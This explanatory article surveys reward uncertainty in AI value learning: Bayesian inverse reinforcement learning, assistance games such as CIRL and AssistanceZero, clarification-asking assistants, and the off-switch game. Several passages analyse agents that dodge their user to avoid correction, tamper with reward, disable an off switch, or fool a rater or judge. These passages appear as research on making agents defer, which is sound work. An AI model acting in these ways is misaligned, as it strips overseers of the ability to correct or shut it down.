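# Reward uncertainty in AI value learning: assistance games, inverse reward design and moral uncertainty

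## Reward functions, and what it means to be uncertain about them

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and an artificial agent built around one tries to maximize the sum of those numbers over time. Usually the designer writes the function down or trains it from data, and the agent then takes it as given. An agent with reward uncertainty instead assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate reward functions, and updates those probabilities as it sees evidence of what people want. The idea belongs to value learning, the branch of AI research on machines that work out their goals from evidence.

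The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Van Roy (2025), in *Specification*, describes as a model of how an environment's state evolves under an agent's actions and random events. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. The next state depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" part). Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state, and its value from state $s$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

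$$V^\pi(s;R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

A related quantity, the optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a;R)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible from then on.

The designer still has to choose $R$. This is easy in chess, where *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. Protecting the queen needs no separate reward because it matters only as far as it helps to win. Outside such narrow domains, nobody can list what every state is worth, so the designer uses a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward that expresses what people want.

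A proxy reward that differs only slightly from the true reward can ruin the result. In one of Van Roy's examples, an agent waits a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal worth $M$, after which it starts again. A designer might give the intermediate state a proxy reward of $M/20$ instead, because it leads to the goal. With $M = 20$ and an average wait of 100 steps, a full circuit earns 21 proxy points in about 102 steps, while staying in the intermediate state earns one point per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and collects a true reward of −1 on every step, the worst average that any policy can get. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on people's choices between clips of play stalled at the top of a ladder that a player has to climb to reach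 a key.

### Why a single estimate is not enough

The obvious repair is to let the agent act on a best estimate of the reward and correct that estimate as people give feedback, but this can give the agent a reason to prevent the feedback. If the agent maximises its current estimate and can foresee that feedback will change it, then, judged by the current estimate, its corrected future self will pursue the wrong thing. Much of the interest in reward uncertainty starts from this problem.

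Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives a simple example. A robot must deliver an item and assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch, and the user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way.

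Assume that the user always speaks up and the robot always obeys. A robot whose current estimate is "home" scores the quiet route at 1. It scores the route past the restaurant at 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will send the item to the office, which is worth 0 under that estimate. The robot will therefore take a detour to stay out of the user's sight if the detour lowers its score by less than 0.4.

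Averaging over the two candidates shrinks the robot's incentive to hide from the user but does not remove it by itself. If the robot scores outcomes with today's weights, home is worth 0.6 and the office 0.4. The quiet route then scores 0.6, and the route past the restaurant scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the robot still gains 0.08 by hiding. Scoring each future with the probabilities the robot would hold *in that future*, after any conversation with the user, removes the incentive. The quiet route is then worth 0.6 and the route past the restaurant is worth 1, so the robot will give up as much as 0.4 in reward to find the user.

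Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of the argument using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of which variables can affect which others and what the agent knows when it acts. These graphs can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function in the machine wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past the user, who fixes it.

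If an agent optimises its current reward function and plans for later changes to that function, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the function will never change, it neither avoids nor seeks out the user, and in this grid it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. A third design treats the user's reward as unknown and the user's correction as data about it. If this agent knows the correction is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. The design that ignores future changes takes the least computation, but Arbital objects that such an agent goes round in circles in some situations, achieving nothing, and that it never looks for information.

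### From a changing goal to a fixed but unknown one

The third design goes back at least to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey worried that agents built to maximise a reward signal would work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed "value learners" instead. These hold a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score whole histories of interaction, and for present purposes the same thing as reward functions) together with a rule for what counts as evidence about them. As *Value learners and wireheading* summarises the proposal, the agent weighs each possible future twice: by the chance of bringing it about, and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if it came to pass. If $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

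$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

$P(U \mid h)$ depends on the whole of $h$, including observations still to come. If the robot instead used the probabilities it holds today, it would again dodge its user. Under Dewey's rule, the agent's beliefs about its goal change but the goal does not, and the agent can treat a question about what is valuable much like a question about where the keys are. Arbital also describes a quite different fix, in which the robot learns preferences about its own conduct. If users are asked whether the robot should avoid them so that they cannot correct it, they will predictably say no. This fix is less principled but easier for a machine with limited computing power, since nobody can calculate Dewey's inner sum exactly in a realistic domain.

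A model in Dewey's style has four parts. The candidate set contains every reward function to which the agent gives nonzero probability. Designers take the candidates from a parameterised family, a dataset, a group of trained networks, random draws or a list of moral theories. The prior is the agent's probability for each candidate before it sees evidence. The observation model gives the probability of each piece of evidence if a given candidate were the true reward. The decision rule determines how the agent chooses while several candidates remain possible, for example by their average or by the worst case. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person knows the reward and a machine has to learn it, has the same four parts.

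The first three parts combine through Bayes' rule. For evidence $D$ and candidates $R_1, \dots, R_n$,

$$P(R_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the agent's probability for candidate $R_i$ once it has seen $D$.

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) applied this rule to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Earlier methods returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one. In the small MDP they used as an example, the expert's preferred action leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward on any one of the three would explain that preference equally well.

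Their observation model is Boltzmann rationality, a model of a noisy chooser who takes better options with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better action, and it strongly affects how much the robot learns from a choice. In the delivery example, the robot might once see the user send a similar parcel to the office. With $\beta = 2$, a user picks the better destination 88% of the time, and the probability of "home" drops from 0.6 to 0.17. With $\beta = 0.5$, a user picks the better destination only 62% of the time, and the probability of "home" drops only to 0.48.

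The agent cannot determine the value of $\beta$, or the form of the model, by making more observations. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* stresses that no type of data contains rewards directly, so every method has to assume some link between the reward and what it observes. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent learns the reward by Bayesian inference, the designer has to supply the observation model, and the agent's conclusions are highly sensitive to both that model and the prior.

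Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A uniform distribution suits a designer who knows nothing about the reward, one with a peak at zero suits problems where most states have negligible rewards, and one with peaks at both extremes suits planning problems with a few goal states. They tested the method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts who were good but not perfect. It recovered both the rewards and a workable policy substantially better than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function. These conditions were favourable, since the simulated experts acted to maximise a reward of the kind the method assumes.

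Scale has been the main obstacle since. The 2007 algorithm draws samples from the posterior, which becomes slow as the number of states grows, and to test a candidate reward it needs to know the best policy for that reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in the opposite direction. In a discounted MDP each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values, and getting from the Q-values to the reward takes a single step:

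$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

So they train a neural network to represent a probability distribution over Q-values and derive the distribution over rewards from it. Theirs is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks including simulated driving and two Atari games. Larger real-world applications of inverse reinforcement learning, such as route-finding in Google Maps, generally still learn one reward function without representing uncertainty about it.

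### When uncertainty changes what an agent does

It is tempting to think that an agent unsure of its reward will be cautious simply because it is unsure. For an agent that maximises expected reward and has nothing more to learn, this is false, and the proof is short. Fix a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$. The policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$V^\pi(s;R) = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

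where $w_\pi(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on $R$. Now average over candidates $R_i$ with probabilities $p_i$:

$$\sum_i p_i\, V^\pi(s;R_i) = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s,s') \sum_i p_i R_i(s') = V^\pi(s;\bar R), \qquad \bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

For every policy, the expected return averaged over the two possible reward functions equals the expected return under their mean, so the same policy maximises both. An agent uncertain between the two reward functions therefore acts exactly like an agent that is certain of their mean.

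Ramachandran and Amir use this result to save work, since planning once for the mean reward is far easier than searching for a policy that does well across the whole posterior. (They state their theorem for every way of combining losses across states. The linear step above secures it only for a plain sum, because measures that penalise large losses more heavily are not linear in the reward.)

The proof needs a policy that cannot respond to new evidence about $R$. Once the agent can learn before it commits itself, it can take one action if the evidence favours the first candidate and another if it favours the second, and the average no longer collapses into a single mean reward. The agent's prospects can only improve:

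$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi \mid D\right]\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi\right]$$

This holds because the policy that is best without the evidence remains available whatever $D$ turns out to be, so choosing after seeing $D$ cannot do worse on average. The gap between the two sides is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. The lecture slides *Value-of-Information* add that information has no value if it will not change the decision, which is the condition that matters most in practice.

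For example, an agent might assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two candidate reward functions. Act A yields 10 if the first candidate is the true reward function and −20 if the second is. Act B yields 2 either way. The agent can also ask a person which candidate is right, which subtracts 1 from its reward. We assume for now that the answer is always correct.

| Choice | First candidate (0.6) | Second candidate (0.4) | Expected value |
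|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Act B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then take the better act | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |

If the agent can't ask, it takes B, just as it would if it were sure that A's reward was −2. If it can ask, it does, and it would give up as much as 4.8 in reward for the answer. But the decision to ask depends on the observation model. If the person answers correctly only 80% of the time, asking has an expected reward of 3.08, which is still better than B. At 70%, the expected reward falls to 1.72, and the agent takes B without asking.

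Uncertainty can also matter through the decision rule. If the bad outcome of A is −5 instead of −20 and the agent can't ask, A's expected reward is 4, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses A. An agent that maximises the worst-case reward chooses B, because B's worst case is 2 and A's is −5. This is the simplest form of risk-averse planning. The agent gives up 2 points of expected reward to avoid any chance of −5, which is sensible if the designer has little confidence in the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

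## Assistance games: the human knows the reward and the machine does not

In the examples so far, the robot has learned by watching or questioning a person. But people who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently, and will often try to teach it something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), therefore treat the person as a second player. Their model is the simplest kind of assistance game, in which a human and a machine pursue the same reward but only the human knows what it is.

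"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins with two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot adopts the reward it infers as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising reward *for the person*, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper fault is that the standard model assumes the person is simply getting on with the task, which leaves no room for the person to teach or the robot to ask questions. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. It would help more to show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

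A CIRL game adds a second set of actions and a hidden parameter to the MDP. It has states $S$, human actions $A^H$, robot actions $A^R$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$. At the start, chance fixes the state and $\theta$ according to the prior. The human sees $\theta$, while the robot knows only the prior. At every step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

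$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $\Theta$ is the candidate set and $P_0$ supplies the prior. The observation model is now the human's policy, which is part of what the players have to work out. It is not a formula fixed in advance, like Boltzmann rationality.

### Why the person teaches and the machine asks

Teaching and learning are not rewarded directly and increase the reward only through what the robot does later. In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

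A person who ignores the robot makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so this person makes two staples. The robot can conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It acts on the mean of the remaining range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Had the person made one of each, the robot would have concluded that $\theta$ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

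One of each is the better opening when 51 exceeds both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that expects the person to play this way still responds to each opening as before, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach, but it doesn't establish how much that matters.

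In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer difference. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the time, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. In an "expert" demonstration, the human went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In an "instructive" one, the human visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real one would not. The robot also learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's choices. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher's demonstration could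 not distinguish between them.

The robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to ask a question. The benefit of asking is the question's value of information, so the robot needs no separate bonus for curiosity. It can also learn without asking in words, by taking an action to which the person would respond differently under different values of $\theta$ and observing the response.

### Turning two players into one

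Games in which two cooperating players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose single agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, and the only thing the robot must retain from the past is its current probabilities over $\theta$. The proof relies on an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their policies before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is clearly infeasible with real people.

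Practical work uses a different reduction, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits to Shah and colleagues (2020). This reduction fixes the human's policy $\pi_H$, which makes the human part of the robot's environment. The result is again a POMDP with a hidden $\theta$, but only the robot makes decisions. After each human action, the robot applies Bayes' rule with $\pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$ as its observation model, then plans in an environment that includes the human's likely responses. Because the human no longer chooses a strategy, the modelled human teaches the robot only if the designer has built teaching into $\pi_H$.

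A block-building task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, shows how much this choice can matter. A person and a robot take turns to place blocks, and the robot considers two target shapes, an L and one other. At one point the person can put the next block on top of the stack or at its side. Either move is a sensible step towards the L, but only a block at the side leads to the other shape. Say the robot gives the other shape a probability of $b$ and assumes that the person ignores it and picks at random between equally good moves. After a block at the side, its probability for the other shape becomes

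$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.3, this comes to 0.46, and the robot builds the L. The person cannot prevent this, because a block on top is even stronger evidence for the L.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume a more strategic person, one who considers how that naive robot would interpret each move. If this person wanted the L, they would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that, in games where this reasoning matches each goal to its own action, one round of it gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, so the robot does not have to solve a POMDP. The designer lists the candidate goals, and the user model rests entirely on assumptions. It starts with an expert who ignores the robot,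 then adds a robot that expects such an expert, a person who anticipates that robot, and a robot that expects such a person.

Real people may not reason like that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot responds more to what people do, whether or not they mean to teach it, so people have more control over the result. That is a fair point, but a casual user could still be worse off. If 30% of people want the other shape and nobody considers how the robot will interpret their actions, a robot that assumes they are acting strategically produces the wrong shape for the half of L-builders who happen to start at the side. That is 35% of all users, compared with 30% for the naive robot.

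*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated play between a human who sees a state of the world and an assistant who sees only the human's actions. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, and measures them by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described assistance games primarily as an analytical tool. Researchers can use them to study how well a given human strategy and robot strategy perform together. CIRL is only the simplest case. The real situation involves many people, changing goals and a great deal of missing information, and people's limits restrict how much they can communicate. He did not think that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would meaningfully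 reduce the risk of catastrophe, because available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the kind of uncertainty that a very capable system would need to track. He did expect benefits for ordinary products, such as recommender systems that could aim at richer goals than clicks.

This defence makes the framework hard to refute, because a failed assistant would be evidence against its human model or inference method, not against the game. It also means the evidence for the approach has to come from assistants that people have built and tried.

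### AssistanceZero

Until recently, that evidence came from toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block or break one, for a total of more than 20,000 possible actions.

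The parameter $\theta$ is the finished house, and there are over $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each game draws its goal from a dataset of houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the team kept some houses back for testing. If $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state into the goal, the reward for a step is the reduction in that distance:

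$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

A correct placement or removal earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, whoever makes it. Some help, like digging out a foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error without a model of what will happen next. PPO failed because most of the assistant's placements are wrong early in training, so the assistant learned not to build. In the four main variants, it built between 0% and 7% of the house. Two of these variants rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant gains by keeping the person from building.

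Their own algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. In chess the program knows the rules and can work out the result of any move. Here the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see. So the network reads the history of play and has four outputs, or "heads":

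- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a reward-parameter head, which gives a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations. In each one it picks a promising assistant action, samples a human response from the fourth head and computes the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible after the new history $h'$,

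$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

and continues until it reaches a situation that the search has not visited before. The value head scores that situation, and the program passes the result back up the tree to update its estimates for the earlier actions. Nobody could sum over $10^{400}$ houses one by one, but the reward adds up cell by cell, so separate probabilities for each cell are enough.

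With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. The human made 158 placements and removals, compared with 200 when building alone, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. A version of the assistant without memory contributed nothing, as one would expect when the evidence about the goal lies in the history. Tree search mattered only during training, since the results did not change when Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off afterwards and let the policy head act directly. The finished assistant can therefore act well without explicitly averaging over possible houses.

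Sixteen people then played with the assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an experienced human player. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to correction impressed several players. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

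The comparison with imitation is somewhat uneven. Laidlaw and colleagues pretrained the imitation-trained assistant on 10,000 simulated games, but could fine-tune it on only nine recorded games of an expert helping someone. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They argue that an assistance game removes one of the main dangers of RLHF, because the assistant earns reward for reaching the true goal and gains nothing by fooling the person who rates it. This is correct for Minecraft, where the training program has the plan of the house and can check the assistant's work against it. For a language model, they suggest using a large collection of written task descriptions as the goals, a second language model as the user, and a third to judge whether the assistant completed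 the task. An assistant might learn to fool that judge instead, although hidden test cases would make this harder for programming tasks.

### Where the human model came from

AssistanceZero needs a fixed human policy to train against, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior for this purpose. They recorded 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping. Two models used no human data. They learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, one with PPO plus some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other with AlphaZero. Three models imitated the recorded games. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to favor actions that are both human-like and useful. The table shows the best model of each type that used human data. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions of what people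 did.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models based only on reward assume that people act close to optimally, but real people took far longer to build the same houses. Speed is probably only part of the explanation. Every correct block is worth one point, so the reward gives little indication of whether someone builds the walls before the roof, and an assistant needs to predict such habits. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and lead to situations that no recorded player was ever in, a drift that planning corrects.

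The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Those trained with purely reward-based humans did worst when paired with the other human models, and those trained with piKL humans did best. Laidlaw and colleagues used a piKL model for the assistant in the study with real players. So the most successful assistance game so far takes its observation model mostly from data and uses a theory of rational choice only to help correct it. Eighteen games provided enough data in a small world with one kind of task, but it is unknown how many would be needed for open-ended requests.

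### Assistants that decide whether to ask

Language models make it possible to play assistance games in conversation, where the hidden parameter is what the user meant. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, an assistant that must choose whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask about it. The shared reward is how well the final result meets the user's true intent, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, answering them or putting up with a wrong result.

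REVOIR gets its candidate intents from a language model, which reads the conversation and writes a few hypotheses in plain English (five in the question-answering tests). The model then scores how well each fits the conversation, and these scores serve as the probabilities. An intent that the model never proposes gets zero probability. The user model is also a language model, prompted to behave like a user with a given intent. To evaluate a question, REVOIR samples an intent, simulates the user's answer, updates its probabilities and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

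The calculation changes if the user can correct mistakes. Take the delivery robot that gives "home" a probability of 0.6, and suppose that asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1. If the delivery is final, acting is worth 0.6 and asking 0.9, so the robot should ask. If the user can redirect the robot to the right address, also with a reduction of 0.1, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the robot should go without asking. Acting is better here because the user has to respond only when the guess was wrong. When users in the tests could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods in that comparison needed more.

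On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences with example users in its prompt and about 50% without them. An earlier system fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR with examples. Letting a model reason for longer did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, the models asked very few questions and seem to have spent the extra effort on composing an answer.

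REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because of the follow-up it allows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different user model from the one that generated the test conversations, which is a stricter test than giving it an exact model of the user. But both user models were language models, and the assistant has not yet been tested with real users.

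Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested their method on people. They trained an assistant, a language model, to ask questions before it writes a prompt for an image generator. The candidate intents are very detailed descriptions of images. For each training example, one model splits a description into separate details, and another removes some of them and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user, also a language model, has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks, and sometimes acts as if it has lost patience. The assistant's reward is the share of the missing details that it recovers.

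In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, participants tried to reproduce a reference image. They came significantly closer and took less time with the trained assistant than with the original model, although the trained assistant asked fewer questions. Unlike REVOIR, this assistant never writes down a list of intents or gives them probabilities, so its uncertainty shows only in what it asks and when it stops.

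## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes a machine defer

An assistant asks a question when it expects to do better with the answer. The same calculation can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop them, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that is unsure what people want will leave its off switch alone. Their model is an assistance game with one decision.

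The machine has an action in mind, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth $U$ to both players, but only the human knows $U$, and the machine has a probability distribution over it. The machine has three options:

- act at once, for example by disabling the switch first, which is worth $U$;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (worth $U$) or switches the machine off (worth 0).

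### The gain from waiting

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. A machine that doesn't wait has to decide on the average, and gets the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The gain from waiting is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is the value of information of the human's decision. It is never negative because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0 for every $U$.

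A second way of writing the gain shows when it disappears. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses in cases where $U$ is negative. Compared with switching off, it captures the gains in cases where $U$ is positive. The machine would otherwise have taken the better of those two alternatives, so the gain is the smaller of the two improvements:

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\}$$

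The incentive to defer is zero only if the machine is certain that the action does no harm ($U \ge 0$) or certain that it does no good ($U \le 0$), whatever the size of $U$. If the machine gives some probability to both a positive and a negative $U$, waiting is strictly best, even if it is 99% confident that the human will approve.

The gain from waiting can be tiny, though. If the machine's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the gain is about 0.17. With a standard deviation of 1, it is under 0.01, and a slight delay would cancel it.

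The machine's reason to defer depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. Suppose instead that lightning might trip the switch, and that the action goes ahead with a fixed probability $p$, regardless of $U$. Waiting then has expected value $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the expected value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. A machine that models its operator's choice as random in this way has no reason to wait for it.

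### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose that $U$ is +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 2, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 3. Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever sign $U$ has. Waiting is then worth

$$0.75 \times 4 \times (1-e) - 0.25 \times 4 \times e = 3 - 4e$$

so the machine defers as long as $e$ is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25, a refusal is as likely to be a mistake about a good action as a correct verdict on a bad one. If the human errs more often than that, the machine would still favor acting after hearing "no", so the answer is useless to it.

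The same sum works for any distribution. With a constant error rate, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - e\,\mathbb{E}|U|$, and deference ends at

$$e^* = \frac{\Delta}{\mathbb{E}|U|}$$

A machine that is certain of the sign of $U$ has $\Delta = 0$, so it won't defer to a human who might make errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right behavior. In their example, an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

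People err more often when little is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who follows Boltzmann rationality and allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. If the machine's beliefs are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which approval becomes likelier as $U$ rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The last term is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it at random. The term before it is the compensation: the human's refusals tend to fall on bad actions. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and shrinks as the human's choices lose touch with $U$.

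Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that gets a noisy indication of each customer's $U$ before it moves. The machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in its model. If there were others, the machine might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide for itself. A machine that had learned all it could would have no reason to defer to the human, which Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference.

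### Obedience over many rounds

Deference can wear off quickly even if the human is the only source. Take the ±4 example with an error rate of 0.1, and let the same decision come up twice. One approval raises the probability that the action is good from 0.75 to 0.96. Acting is now worth 3.71 and waiting 3.46, so after a single "yes" the machine no longer asks. (After a single "no" it would still ask again.)

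In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this process in a more general setting. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. Milli and colleagues track obedience, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order.

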